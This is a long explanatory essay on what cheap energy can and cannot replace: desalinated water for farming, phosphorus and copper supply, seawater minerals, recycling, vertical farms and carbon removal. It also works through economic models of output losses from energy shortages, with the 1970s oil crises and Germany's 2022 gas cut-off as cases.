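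If the world's farm water had to travel 300 kilometres and climb 300 metres on average, pumping would add about 2 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. This would raise the electricity for farms from 26% to 44% of world demand, not counting the cost of the pipelines. Countries can sometimes avoid this pumping by exchanging water. If a coastal city switches to desalinated water, farmers upstream can keep the river water that the city used to take.

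### Places that depend on desalination

The Middle East and North Africa have more than 40% of the world's desalination capacity. Their plants make 12 cubic kilometres of water a year, about the flow of the Euphrates, but this is only 3.5% of the fresh water the region withdraws. Two-thirds of the desalinated water is for drinking, and the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait get almost all their municipal water from desalination.

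Saudi Arabia produces more than 11.1 million cubic metres of desalinated water a day, according to Menon, or about 4 cubic kilometres a year. At 1,000 cubic metres a tonne, that would grow only about 4 million tonnes of wheat. The kingdom harvested about that much each year in the early 1990s, using water from ancient aquifers that rain hardly refills. When the aquifers ran down, the government turned to imports rather than desalinated water. It phased out its purchases of local wheat from 2008, though it later let farmers grow some again.

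Israel used desalination to end a chronic water shortage in its cities. The Sea of Galilee, a lake that was once the country's main source of fresh water, provided 513 million cubic metres in 2001–02, according to Energy Monitor's *Is Desalination Expensive*. Plants on the Mediterranean now supply most of the country's drinking water. Tamar Zandberg, then the environment minister, told Energy Monitor that television campaigns urging people to save water had traumatised her generation, and that desalination had ended them. Farmers benefit indirectly, because Israel treats nearly 90% of its sewage and sends most of it to farms, where it makes up much of the water used.

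Youssef Brouziyne of the International Water Management Institute expects other countries to do the same. In Think Global Health's *Iran War Threatens Water Desalination in the Middle East*, he says that energy and cost limit the direct use of desalinated water on farms, and that farmers can usually get more from recycled wastewater. Oman is moving in that direction with three new schemes, worth about $29 million, that will supply treated water to more than 100 farms (Al Tamimi, 2026, *Nama Water launches RO 11m treated water projects*).

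The plant at Carlsbad in California has been much more controversial. It opened in 2015 after years of lawsuits, many of them about harm to marine life. It cost about $1 billion, including a pipeline, and can produce 190,000 cubic metres a day, so it cost nearly five times as much per unit of capacity as Hassyan. Its first customers paid around $1.80 per cubic metre. San Diego County's water authority also agreed to pay for a minimum quantity every year, whether or not it needed the water, so residents cannot reduce that part of the cost by using less.

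High costs like these have little to do with energy. *Pipe Parity Analysis of Seawater Desalination in the United States* compares three American plants with one in Israel and finds that they use similar amounts of energy. Some of the American plants cost more because of high initial investment, including land and permits. The study also finds that the share of capacity a plant uses affects the cost of its water more than anything else. A plant that a city builds for droughts and leaves idle in wet years therefore makes very expensive water.

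Saving water can be a better response to drought than desalination. During Australia's long drought in the early 2000s, south-east Queensland first focused on reducing demand, and each resident's water use fell by 40% over a decade. Perth expanded desalination, which relieved the shortage but doubled the energy used to supply each unit of water, and water use there fell by only about 10%.

Dependence on desalination also makes drinking water vulnerable to attack. During the war that began in February 2026, strikes damaged a plant in Bahrain and one on the Iranian island of Qeshm that supplied 30 villages. Some Gulf states keep emergency reserves, but these may last only days or weeks. A city that runs out of drinking water has to find more almost at once, whereas a country short of imported grain usually has time to look for another supplier.

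### Brine

A plant that turns half its seawater into fresh water returns the other half to the sea as brine about twice as salty. The world produces more than 150 million cubic metres of brine a day, according to Ambulkar, Campbell and colleagues in *Desalination and salt production (liquid salt)*, a chapter of a United Nations ocean assessment. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Qatar produce 55% of the brine.

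Brine is denser than seawater, so without good mixing it sinks and spreads along the seabed, where it can harm seagrass, corals and small animals that cannot move away. It also carries chemicals that desalination plants use to clean the water and protect the membranes. The salt usually disperses quickly, and most of the damage happens close to the outfall, but shallow bays with weak currents are more vulnerable. Intake pipes cause separate harm by drawing in fish eggs and larvae.

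Operators can reduce the damage by discharging brine through nozzles that mix it with seawater, or by diluting it first with cooling water from a power station. Elimelech and Phillip describe a widely shared view that the harm need not be substantial if plants take such precautions, but add that nobody has studied the long-term effects well enough to be sure. Brine disposal accounts for 5 to 33% of the cost of desalination, according to Ambulkar and colleagues, and is especially difficult inland, where there is no sea to dilute the brine.

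Desalination could not make the oceans noticeably saltier, because they hold more than a billion cubic kilometres of water and nearly all the fresh water eventually returns to them. But replacing all the water people withdraw with desalinated water would produce over 70 times as much brine as desalination does today. The damage would depend on the number and location of the outfalls.

### Could staple crops ever use it?

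Desalinated water is already economical for some crops. A good greenhouse can grow a tonne of tomatoes with perhaps 40 cubic metres of water. At the average Mediterranean price, that water costs about $40, while the tomatoes may sell for $1,000 or more. This is why farmers near Agadir in Morocco irrigate vegetables with desalinated seawater, though paying the same price for water would ruin a wheat farmer.

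Cheap electricity would reduce the cost of desalinated water for a tonne of wheat grown at the coast only from $365 to $290. It would help more with pumping water inland, where energy makes up more of the cost. People who expect energy to become very cheap think staple crops could be grown with desalinated water, but the desalination plants would also have to become much cheaper.

Greenhouses save a lot of water by trapping the vapour that plants give off, and Armstrong relied on them in his 2011 estimate for Practical Ethics. But a hectare of wheat produces grain worth perhaps $1,500 a year, while even a simple plastic greenhouse can cost $100,000 a hectare. For wheat, the greenhouse would cost much more than the water it saved.

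Crops that need less water and irrigation that wastes less are more promising. Crops can save only so much, because leaves lose water whenever they open their pores to take in carbon dioxide. If breeders and farmers halved the water needed for a tonne of wheat to 500 cubic metres, electricity were free, and desalination plants cost half as much to build, the water would cost about 17 cents per cubic metre, or $84 per tonne of wheat. Some farmers on dry coasts might pay that. But crops that need less water also make rivers and rain go further, which reduces the need for desalination. Ambulkar and colleagues cite an estimate that more efficient irrigation could cut demand for desalination by 30 to 60% by 2050.

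Importing wheat is the strongest alternative to growing it with desalinated water. Each tonne imported saves a dry country 1,000 tonnes of water, and shipping it usually costs well under $100. A government might still pay to grow wheat with desalinated water if it feared losing access to imports. It could also store grain, which keeps for years and would remain available during a war even if power stations or coastal plants stopped working.

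## What energy cannot replace

Goeller and Weinberg thought society could rely on practically inexhaustible materials such as iron, aluminium, glass and cement, with little loss of comfort. They made exceptions for phosphorus, a few trace elements that crops need, and the carbon and hydrogen in fossil fuels, which have not yet combined with oxygen.

They also imagined a substance called "demandite", an average of all the non-renewable minerals people use, counted by molecules. Wernick, Herman and colleagues (1997), in *Materialization and Dematerialization*, repeated the calculation for the United States. Fossil fuels made up 83% of demandite in 1968 and 87% in 1990. Most of the rest was sand, while copper, zinc and lead together made up less than 0.1%. These shares are a poor guide to importance, since a machine made mostly of steel may not work without a little copper.

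Other energy sources can replace fossil fuels as fuel, and they can also power the production of hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, which can be made into plastic. The world produces over 400 million tonnes of plastic a year. If plastic took as much electricity per tonne as synthetic jet fuel, making it all this way would use about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, a third of what power stations now generate.

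Trace elements matter little because crops need so little of them. A 5-tonne wheat harvest removes about 150 grams of zinc and 25 grams of copper from a hectare, so farmers could still afford these metals at prices too high for most other uses.

### Phosphorus

Phosphorus is part of DNA's backbone and of ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, and no other element can replace it. Nitrogen is just as irreplaceable in protein, but every country has plenty of it in the air. Phosphorus has no such reservoir, so farmers depend on phosphate rock, which a few countries mine.

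Jasinski (2026) estimates in *Phosphate Rock* that the world mined 250 million tonnes in 2025 and has reserves of 73 billion tonnes, meaning rock that companies could mine profitably today. The reserves would last about 290 years at the present rate. Total resources, which include rock that is now too expensive to mine, exceed 300 billion tonnes, enough for 1,200 years. Jasinski expects the use of phosphate in fertiliser to grow by about 1.9% a year until 2029. If mining kept growing that fast, the reserves would last 100 years and the resources 170, but demand is unlikely to grow for so long if the world's population levels off.

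The distribution of phosphate rock is a more immediate concern. Morocco has 68% of the world's reserves. China mines 44% of the world's supply, but at that rate it would use up its own reserves in about 31 years.

If the good deposits ever ran out, people could extract phosphorus from ordinary rock, which contains about 0.1%. Digging up a tonne of rock, crushing it and sorting out the useful mineral takes about 0.3 gigajoules, according to the geologist Brian Skinner's calculations for copper mining in *Earth resources* (1979). Phosphorus in ordinary rock mostly sits in separate grains of a mineral called apatite, so a mill could in principle sort it out too. If the mill recovered 80% of it, producing a tonne of phosphorus would take about 390 gigajoules. Supplying the 21 million tonnes that farmers now use each year would take 8 exajoules, about as much energy as the world uses to make ammonia.

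Extracting phosphorus from ordinary rock would also mean digging up 26 billion tonnes a year. At $10 per tonne of rock, roughly what a large open-pit copper mine spends, the phosphorus would cost about 16 times as much as it does in phosphate rock today. But each person's share would be only about $30 a year. A study by Frederick Wells, described in a 1970s article by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, also concluded that the cost per person would probably not be prohibitive. Wells estimated that ordinary rock could supply 20 billion people with phosphorus for 509,000 years.

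Recycling would be a better first step. If people recycle a constant share of a material,

total use = amount mined ÷ (1 − share recycled),

so recycling 80% of the phosphorus would make each tonne go five times as far. Sewage alone could not provide that much. People excrete about half a kilogram of phosphorus each per year, or 4 million tonnes in total, which is a fifth of what farmers use. Treatment plants can recover some of it as fertiliser, but this typically costs several dollars per kilogram of phosphorus, compared with less than a dollar in mined rock. Most of the rest ends up in manure, soil and rivers. Ayres worried that soil quickly locks phosphate into insoluble compounds, though long field trials have found that crops can take up much of it in later years.

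Making fertiliser from phosphate rock also takes sulphuric acid, and most of the sulphur for it comes from cleaning oil and gas. The IEA reports that disrupted sulphur exports in 2026 raised the price of the acid, which miners also use to extract copper, nickel and cobalt. If the world stopped using oil and gas, it would have to get its sulphur from minerals such as gypsum. These minerals contain plenty of sulphur, but extracting it would take more energy and new factories.

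### Copper and the mineralogical barrier

The energy needed to produce a metal depends heavily on the ore grade, the share of metal in the rock. Skinner's figures for copper come to roughly

gigajoules per tonne of copper = 0.54 ÷ grade + 46.

Digging up and milling a tonne of ore takes 0.54 gigajoules, including an allowance for removing waste rock and for copper lost in the mill. Smelting and refining take another 46 gigajoules per tonne of copper, whatever the ore's grade. At a grade of 0.7%, the total is 0.54 ÷ 0.007 + 46 = 123 gigajoules per tonne of copper.

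AME, a consultancy that keeps a database of mines, found that the average grade of copper ore fell from 0.75% in 2005 to 0.56% in 2023. The IEA says grades have fallen 40% in 25 years, largely because miners are exhausting their reserves, according to Global Trade Review's *Copper market faces “major risks” at supply shortage looms*.

Arndt and Philibert (2025) are less worried, arguing that better technology has let miners use poorer ore without major increases in energy use, and that copper reserves have kept growing. The formula makes their claim about energy use plausible. With unchanged technology, the fall in grade since 2005 would have raised energy use per tonne by about 21%, and better equipment could offset much of that. Ayres reports that the most advanced smelting and refining plants need 10 gigajoules per tonne instead of 46.

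Skinner was more concerned about what would happen after the ores ran out. In ore, copper forms its own minerals, usually compounds with sulphur. In ordinary rock it is too scarce for that, and its atoms replace more common atoms of similar size in other minerals, especially a dark mica called biotite. As with lead, a refinery would then have to break down the crystals chemically to extract the metal. Skinner called this change the "mineralogical barrier".

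He estimated the energy for this from a process that extracts aluminium oxide from clay, which resembles mica. The table shows his results converted to gigajoules per tonne of copper.

| Copper in the rock | Copper in its own minerals | Copper inside mica |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 120 | 850 |
| 0.1% | 580 | 5,700 |
| 0.01% | 5,400 | 56,000 |

Sulphide ores contain at least about 0.1% copper, and large bodies of ordinary rock contain less. Miners who move from the poorest ore to ordinary rock therefore face both a lower grade and a much harder process.

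The world could supply enough energy to produce its copper from ore with a grade of 0.1%. Producing the 28 million tonnes of refined copper it uses each year from such ore would take about 16 exajoules, or 2.4% of primary energy. Ordinary rock averages about 0.006% copper, and getting the same amount from it would take around 2,600 exajoules, four times the world's primary energy supply. Skinner's method extrapolates a long way from clay, and he thought it was optimistic. A process that uses less energy might exist, since nobody has had much reason to look for one.

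The barrier is probably a long way off. If the average grade kept falling at the rate AME found, it would take a little over a century to reach 0.1%. Skinner thought that between 0.001% and 0.01% of a scarce metal is in ore minerals. For copper in the continental crust, even the lower share is about 13 billion tonnes, enough for over 450 years at the present rate of use, though much of it may be too deep or too scattered to mine. Skinner expected global limits on metals to appear within a century of 1979. Nearly half that time has passed, and copper production is still growing.

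Silicon, iron, aluminium, titanium and magnesium don't have this problem, because they form their own minerals in many common rocks. They could replace scarcer metals in many uses, but not always well. Thomas Graedel looked for substitutes for 62 metals and similar elements, according to Scientific American's *Elemental Urgency*. None had a good substitute in all its uses, and a dozen had inadequate substitutes or none in their main uses. This makes Goeller and Weinberg's "little loss" seem too optimistic. But Graedel considered today's products, and engineers can also redesign a product so that it no longer needs the metal.

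### Lithium and uranium from seawater

The sea contains about 230 billion tonnes of lithium and 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium. Both are already dissolved, so extracting them would not require crushing rock, but it would require processing a very large amount of water. The table assumes that a plant recovers all of the metal in that water. Its lithium production figure comes from *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026).

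| | Lithium | Uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Grams per cubic metre of seawater | 0.17 | 0.0033 |
| World production or use (tonnes a year) | 290,000 | about 68,000 |
| Seawater needed (cubic kilometres a year) | 1,700 | 21,000 |
| Thermodynamic minimum (kilowatt-hours per tonne) | 1,500 | 60 |
| Lifting the water 10 metres (kilowatt-hours per tonne) | 200,000 | 10 million |

Separating lithium from seawater could take very little energy, but lifting the water by 10 metres would take over 100 times the minimum needed for separation. If a plant also had to clean the water, it might use 1 kilowatt-hour per cubic metre, as desalination plants do for everything besides removing salt. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $290,000 per tonne of lithium, six times its value in 2025.

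Desalination brine is an easier source of lithium than seawater, because the plants have already pumped and cleaned the water and the brine contains twice as much lithium. But all the brine that the world's desalination plants discharge in a year contains only about 19,000 tonnes of lithium, 6% of annual world production. Nobody needs to extract lithium from the sea yet, because known resources on land total about 150 million tonnes, enough for over 500 years at the present rate of production.

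Uranium is 50 times more dilute in seawater than lithium. A tonne of natural uranium provides roughly 40 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in an ordinary reactor, and pumping the seawater needed to extract it would use a quarter of that. Researchers therefore leave absorbent fibres in the sea and let currents bring the water to them. A Japanese team collected about a kilogram of uranium oxide this way around 2000. Most estimates put the cost at several times the price of mined uranium, largely because of the fibres and the work of handling them at sea.

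Breeder reactors could make the price of uranium from seawater acceptable. MacDonald (1978), in *Long-Term Availability of Natural Resources*, assumes that a breeder gets 75 times as much heat from a tonne of uranium oxide as an ordinary reactor, so fuel would be a tiny part of its costs even at that price. The sea could then supply uranium for a very long time if someone could build breeders cheaply, which Weinberg's generation failed to do.

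### Can people recover scattered matter?

Georgescu-Roegen thought the economy would eventually run short of usable matter even if it had unlimited energy. Tyres leave rubber on the road and coins wear thin, and he doubted anyone could gather up the particles. In the late 1970s he proposed a "fourth law" of thermodynamics, which would make complete recycling impossible. Because Earth receives sunlight but practically no new matter, industry would then slowly lose its materials.

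Physicists do not accept this as a law. The minimum energy for recovery rises only with the logarithm of dilution, so recovery is always possible in principle. Living things have used sunlight to recycle carbon and nitrogen for billions of years.

An economy can stop mining a material even if each year it recovers only a small share of what it has thrown away. Suppose that each year it loses 1,000 tonnes of copper to rubbish dumps and can recover 1% of the copper they contain. Copper will accumulate in the dumps until they hold 100,000 tonnes. Annual recovery will then equal annual losses, and the economy can stop mining copper.

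Georgescu-Roegen's concern makes more sense as a claim about the cost of recovering materials. The copper example works only if the copper stays in accessible dumps rather than spreading through the world's soil. Wernick and colleagues report that 30% of the industrial minerals Americans used in 1990 dispersed into the environment and became practically unrecoverable. Recycling supplied more than 70% of the demand for lead, because car batteries are easy to collect. Lead in petrol and paint had been much harder to recover. Designing products so that their materials stay together can therefore save far more energy than improving methods of collecting dispersed materials.

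### The economists' reply

Many economists object to the idea of a fixed stock that people use up. Humphreys contrasts it with the "opportunity cost" view, which measures scarcity by what people must give up to get another tonne. IIED's *Findings and Implications* argues that serious depletion of minerals would raise costs slowly over years or decades, unlike a car running out of petrol, and that signs of it would appear long before any serious shortage. Higher prices would encourage people to use less, recycle more, explore for new deposits and invent substitutes.

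This happened quickly with lithium. Jaskula reports that the price of lithium carbonate rose from $11,700 a tonne in 2021 to $63,700 in 2022. Companies opened new mines, explorers found more lithium, and by 2025 the price had fallen to $9,000. World production grew by 31% that year.

Lithium had plenty of undeveloped deposits, though, and a price rise can't create phosphorus or remove the mineralogical barrier. MacDonald describes a mild pessimism in which markets work but mining takes a growing share of labour and capital, leaving less for everything else. He notes that this is hard to distinguish from cautious optimism, the view that there will always be enough materials at a price.

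The harm would depend on how much people spend on the material. In 2026 copper traded at almost $14,000 a tonne, according to *Acid test*, an article on the industry news site Mining.com. At that price, a year's consumption costs about $390 billion, or 0.3% of world output. A tenfold price increase would be painful, but it would take at most about 3% of output, and less once people switched to aluminium. Extracting copper from ordinary rock would raise the energy needed several hundredfold, and people would give up most uses of copper rather than pay for that.

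### Land and vertical farms

Energy can replace some farmland. In a vertical farm, crops grow on stacked shelves under electric lights. Growing a kilogram of lettuce this way takes roughly 10 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 50 cents at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and shoppers may pay several dollars for that kilogram.

Wheat is much harder because it contains far more energy than lettuce, and the lights have to supply it all. A kilogram of grain holds about 4.2 kilowatt-hours. Good lamps turn about 70% of their electricity into light that plants can use, and under good conditions wheat stores about 4% of that light in its grain. The electricity per kilogram is therefore

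4.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.04) = 150 kilowatt-hours,

before any cooling. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tonne of wheat would need $7,500 of electricity, 30 times its usual price. Even at 1 cent, the electricity would cost $1,500. Growing the world's 800 million tonnes of wheat this way would take nearly four times all the electricity the world generates.

Growing wheat indoors might not save any land if the electricity came from solar panels. A solar farm in a sunny place produces about 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare each year, enough to grow about 7 tonnes of wheat indoors. A good wheat field produces about as much per hectare. But the panels could be put in a desert, and nuclear power would need much less land.

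Energy can provide more usable space, but it cannot give everyone a home on the same popular street. Engineers can build higher, and Singapore has enlarged its territory by about a quarter by filling in the sea. Fast transport also lets people live further from a city centre.

### Ecosystems and a stable climate

Ayres tested the idea of unlimited substitution by imagining a barren planet of the right size and temperature. He asked whether people could make it habitable within 200 years, using only sunlight, water and average rock. He thought they could not, because they would need plants for food and oxygen, and nobody knows how to design a stable ecosystem.

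Machines can do some of the work of ecosystems for small numbers of people. An electrolyser could make one person's oxygen with about 5.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, less than the average person now uses. Replacing the pollination and fertile soil that concerned Ehrlich would be much harder, and lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle than lack of energy. More energy also won't bring back an extinct species.

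Energy can do more for the climate, because machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air. The thermodynamic minimum is about 0.12 megawatt-hours per tonne, but current designs need 2 to 3, mostly as heat. At 2 megawatt-hours per tonne, removing the 38 billion tonnes that fossil fuels and industry emit each year would take 76,000 terawatt-hours, more than half of all the energy that users now receive. Avoiding the emissions is usually much cheaper. Removal could still offset the last few sources and reduce the carbon dioxide left by past emissions, but it would not restore melted ice sheets on any useful timescale.

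### Attention and time

Cheap energy can save people time by running machines that do their work, but it can't lengthen the day. Those machines can replace a person when the customer only wants a result, such as clean clothes, but not when the customer wants someone's company or a performer wants an audience.

Energy can speed up some construction too. Heat makes concrete harden faster, and aircraft can deliver parts in a day instead of a month. But a new copper mine often takes more than 15 years to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes into drilling, permits, negotiations and raising money, which free electricity would hardly shorten.

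S&P Global's *Copper faces 30% supply deficit by 2035, IEA warns at UK summit* (2025) reports that an IEA analyst predicts a copper shortage of up to 30% by 2035, and lists long development times among the causes. People can't use copper that nobody has produced, so if the forecast is right, prices will have to rise until some buyers switch to another material or do without. New mines and better designs could meet much of the demand over several decades, but they won't help a company that needs a transformer next year.

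## What an energy shortage does to output

Every industry needs energy, yet spending on it is usually less than a tenth of output. Economists and physicists disagree about whether this small share is a good guide to how much output falls when energy runs short.

### How energy can be both essential and cheap

The price of energy depends on the least valuable use that people still pay for. A household with only one kilowatt-hour of electricity a day would use it for lights, a phone and perhaps a small fridge, and might pay several dollars for it. A household with 30 kilowatt-hours a day also heats its spare room, and would give up the last kilowatt-hour to save 20 cents. Every kilowatt-hour sells at the same price, so this household pays 20 cents for the first one too.

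Firms behave in a similar way. A firm keeps buying energy until another dollar's worth adds only a dollar to its output. If it then loses a dollar's worth of energy, it loses about a dollar of output. An economy that spends 5% of its output on energy would therefore lose about 0.05% of output if its energy supply fell by 1%. In symbols,

Δln *Y* ≈ *s* × Δln *E*,

where *Y* is output, *E* is the energy supply and *s* is the energy cost share, or spending on energy as a fraction of total output. Δln means the change in the natural logarithm, which for small changes is nearly the same as the percentage change.

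This applies a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In his version, the change is in one industry's productivity, and the weight is that industry's sales divided by the economy's output. The theorem holds for any network of suppliers and customers if markets are competitive and the change is small.

Real economies don't fully meet these conditions. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) shows that the theorem generally fails when firms have costly debts and incomplete information. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) points out that the theorem describes the economy after it has fully adjusted. A sudden shortage can do more damage while firms are still looking for other suppliers.

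### Why large cuts do more harm

Baqaee and Farhi (2019) argue in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that Hulten's theorem can be badly wrong for large shocks. They compare the retailer Walmart with electricity producers as a group, each of which has sales equal to about 4% of American output. The theorem implies that the same small setback to either would do the same harm. But if Walmart closed, its customers could shop elsewhere, while a country that lost its power stations would be severely harmed.

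The difference depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily other inputs replace energy. When σ is 0, firms need energy in fixed proportion to everything else, as the aluminium smelter does. When σ is 1, spending on energy stays at the same share of output however scarce energy becomes. When σ is between 0 and 1, scarcity raises the price of energy enough to increase that share, and each further cut in energy reduces output by more than the one before.

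Baqaee and Farhi add a second term to account for this. In the simplest version of their model, where workers cannot move between industries, it gives

Δln *Y* ≈ *s* × Δln *E* + ½ × *s*(1 − *s*)(1 − 1/σ)(Δln *E*)².

Suppose that energy has a cost share of 5%, σ is 0.1 and the supply falls by 10%. The first term is 0.05 × (−0.1), a loss of 0.5% of output. The second is ½ × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 − 10) × 0.01, a further loss of 0.2%. The total loss is about 0.7%. If the supply fell by 20% instead, the first term would double and the second would quadruple.

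Even this approximation is too low for big cuts. Economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity instead:

*Y* = [*s* × *E*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *s*)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here *Y* and *E* are fractions of their present levels, *s* is the present cost share, and all other inputs stay the same. The table gives the loss of output for a cost share of 5%.

| Cut in energy | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0 |
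|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 20% |
| 30% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 30% |

The last two columns differ greatly for small cuts. A little flexibility prevents most of the damage, because energy is a small part of firms' costs and they can afford to pay much more for it while they adapt. But with a 30% cut and σ at 0.1, the loss is more than four times what one would predict from the cost share alone.

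### Why extra energy adds less

When σ is 0.5, the production function simplifies to

*Y* = 1 ÷ (*s* ÷ *E* + 1 − *s*).

The next table uses this formula with a cost share of 6%.

| Energy supply compared with today | Change in output |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | −86% |
| One tenth | −35% |
| Half | −6% |
| Double | +3% |
| Ten times | +6% |
| Unlimited | +6% |

Losing nearly all energy would be ruinous, but unlimited energy would raise output by only 6.4% (1 ÷ 0.94 = 1.064), because workers, machines and materials would eventually limit it. If σ were exactly 1, output would have no ceiling, but it would still rise slowly as energy use grew. Vernon and Dourado's 17-fold increase in energy use would then add 19% to output, compared with 6% when σ is 0.5.

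This asymmetry explains part of the dispute about energy. Some people rightly point out that a modern economy would collapse without energy, while others rightly doubt that a lot more of it would make present activities much more productive.

The calculation holds capital fixed. Higher output would allow more investment, and in a standard growth model where a third of income goes to capital, this would eventually raise the gain from 6% to about 10%.

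A more important omission is new uses of energy. In the 1850s aluminium was a precious metal, and no estimate based on how people then used energy could have predicted the aircraft industry. Very cheap energy might lead to products nobody has thought of yet, or to large-scale versions of processes that are too expensive today, as Weinberg hoped. It could also provide more of some inputs that the function holds fixed, such as water and fertiliser. The 6% is therefore an estimate of what free energy would add to what people already do. It also leaves out inventions that save energy, which matter more over decades than over a year.

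### Does the cost share understate energy's contribution?

The German physicist Reiner Kümmel has argued since the 1980s that energy contributes far more to output than its cost share suggests. He and his colleagues measure this contribution by energy's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when energy use rises by 1%. Under Hulten's theorem, this elasticity should equal energy's cost share. Kümmel estimates it directly from decades of data on output, capital, labour and energy.

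His production function is

*y* = *e* × exp[*a*(2 − (*l* + *e*) ÷ *k*) + *ac*(*l* ÷ *e* − 1)],

where *y*, *k*, *l* and *e* are output, capital, labour and energy relative to a base year. He chooses *a* and *c* to make the function fit the history of output as closely as possible. In the base year, the output elasticities are 2*a* for capital, *a*(*c* − 1) for labour and 1 − *a* − *ac* for energy. If *a* is 0.2 and *c* is 1.5, they come to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

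Kümmel's group found similar figures for West Germany. The elasticity of output with respect to energy was around 0.5, about ten times energy's cost share, while labour's elasticity was far below its cost share of roughly two-thirds. If these estimates are right, a 10% cut in energy reduces output by about 5%.

Ayres, who wrote about the limits of substitution, developed the idea with Benjamin Warr in *Accounting for Growth* (2005). They replaced energy with useful work, which is the energy supply multiplied by the efficiency with which machines and furnaces used it. With this change, Kümmel's function reproduced most of America's growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s, much of which is attributed in standard models to unexplained technical progress.

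Firms would normally buy more energy until the benefit of an extra unit fell to its price. Kümmel argues that technical limits stop them. A factory whose machines already run at full capacity cannot use more electricity, and its owner can automate only so many jobs at a time. Prices then need not reflect what each input contributes to output. This is a reasonable objection to applying Hulten's theorem to sudden losses of energy. It is less convincing for gains, because extra energy would add nothing to the output of machines already at full capacity.

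Econometricians have several objections to the estimates. Output, capital and energy use rose together for most of the twentieth century, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. A flexible function can fit such smooth trends well even if its coefficients are wrong. Multiplying energy by its efficiency also moves technical progress into the energy variable, so it is not surprising that Ayres and Warr found less progress left to explain.

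Causation can also run the other way, since people use more energy as they get richer. *Is There Really Granger Causality Between Energy Use and Output?* (Bruns, Gross and Stern, 2014) combines the results of 75 studies that tested whether changes in energy use help to predict later changes in output, or the reverse. The most robust result, found in studies that took energy prices into account, was that output helps to predict energy use.

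None of this proves that energy's output elasticity equals its cost share. Sudden shortages are better evidence than long trends because wars and embargoes cause them, rather than growth itself.

### The oil crises of the 1970s

Crude oil cost $3.50 a barrel in 1972. The price reached $37 in 1980, after exporting countries restricted supply and after revolution and war disrupted production in Iran and Iraq. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that world oil production fell 13% below its trend between 1973 and 1980.

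Spending on crude was 1.8% of world output in 1972, so Hulten's theorem implies that a 13% shortfall in crude would reduce output by 1.8% × 13% = 0.23%. By 1979, the share had risen to 7.6%. Baqaee and Farhi use the average of the two shares, 4.7%, to include the second-order effect, which raises the estimated loss to 0.61%. In the constant-elasticity function, a 13% shortfall would raise the share from 1.8% to 7.6% if σ were about 0.08, so oil was very hard to replace in the short run.

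The actual recessions were deeper. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) cites figures showing that American output shrank by 2.5% after the first crisis. It also cites James Hamilton's finding that people bought fewer cars after oil shocks, and that this explained much of the fall in output. When people spend less, some workers lose their jobs and then cut their own spending. Neither Hulten's theorem nor the second-order term includes this effect.

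Kümmel's elasticity implies a larger direct loss. Oil supplied a little under half of the world's energy, so a 13% shortfall in oil meant about 6% less energy. With an elasticity of a half, that would reduce output by about 3%. This is closer to the size of the recessions, but central banks also raised interest rates sharply around the time of several oil shocks. Nobody has convincingly separated the effect of the rate rises from that of the oil shortages.

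### Germany without Russian gas

Germany bought 55% of its natural gas from Russia before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Less than two weeks after the invasion, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that German output would fall by between 0.5% and 3% if those imports stopped.

Their simplest calculation used the constant-elasticity function. Gas made up about 1% of German spending. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, were 1, losing 20% of the gas would reduce output by 0.2%. If σ were 0.05, the loss would be 2.7%, and with no substitution it would be 20%. They also used a model with 40 countries and 30 industries to allow for damage spreading from one firm to the next.

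Many people in German industry and politics thought the damage would be catastrophic. They argued that without gas, glassworks would stop making bottles, drug companies would have nothing to put medicine in, and hospitals would suffer. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Studies financed by trade unions and a business association predicted losses of 6 to 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

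Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia reduced deliveries from June and stopped them at the end of August. Moll and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original forecast, compared the following nine months with the same months in earlier years. The lost Russian gas equalled 41% of normal consumption. Extra imports, especially from Norway, provided 33%, and Germans used 20% less gas, which also left some to store. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%.

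German output grew by almost 2% in 2022, but it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper cut production by nearly 20%, while production in the rest of industry fell only slightly. BASF made much less ammonia in Germany and replaced it with supplies from its plants abroad and from other producers. Customers could often buy from other suppliers too, because about 300 products account for 90% of industrial gas use and most of them are widely traded.

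This outcome contradicts the idea of fixed proportions. Engineers and economists can reach such different answers because a furnace may run only on gas, but its owner can close it and import the glass instead. The economy is therefore more flexible than its individual machines, and it becomes more flexible over time.

Spending on gas rose from 1% of total German spending to about 4% at its peak. In the constant-elasticity function, that increase and a 20% cut in use correspond to a σ of about 0.14 and a direct loss of only 0.5% of output. But Germans also lost income because they paid foreigners more for the gas they still used. At the peak, these extra payments took as much as another 3% of their spending. This loss does not appear in inflation-adjusted output.

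The comparison with other years also understates the loss, because Germany would probably have grown faster without the crisis. Economists who measure output against its earlier trend put the first-year loss at about 4%, which is larger than the original forecast but well below 12%. That estimate is uncertain because the trend is hard to judge so soon after a pandemic, and it covers the whole energy crisis, not just the gas cut-off.

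Kümmel's theory also fits the episode better than one might expect. Gas provided 27% of Germany's primary energy, so using 20% less gas meant using about 5% less energy if nothing replaced it. With an output elasticity of a half, this would reduce output by a little under 3%, which is within the range that Bachmann and colleagues forecast.

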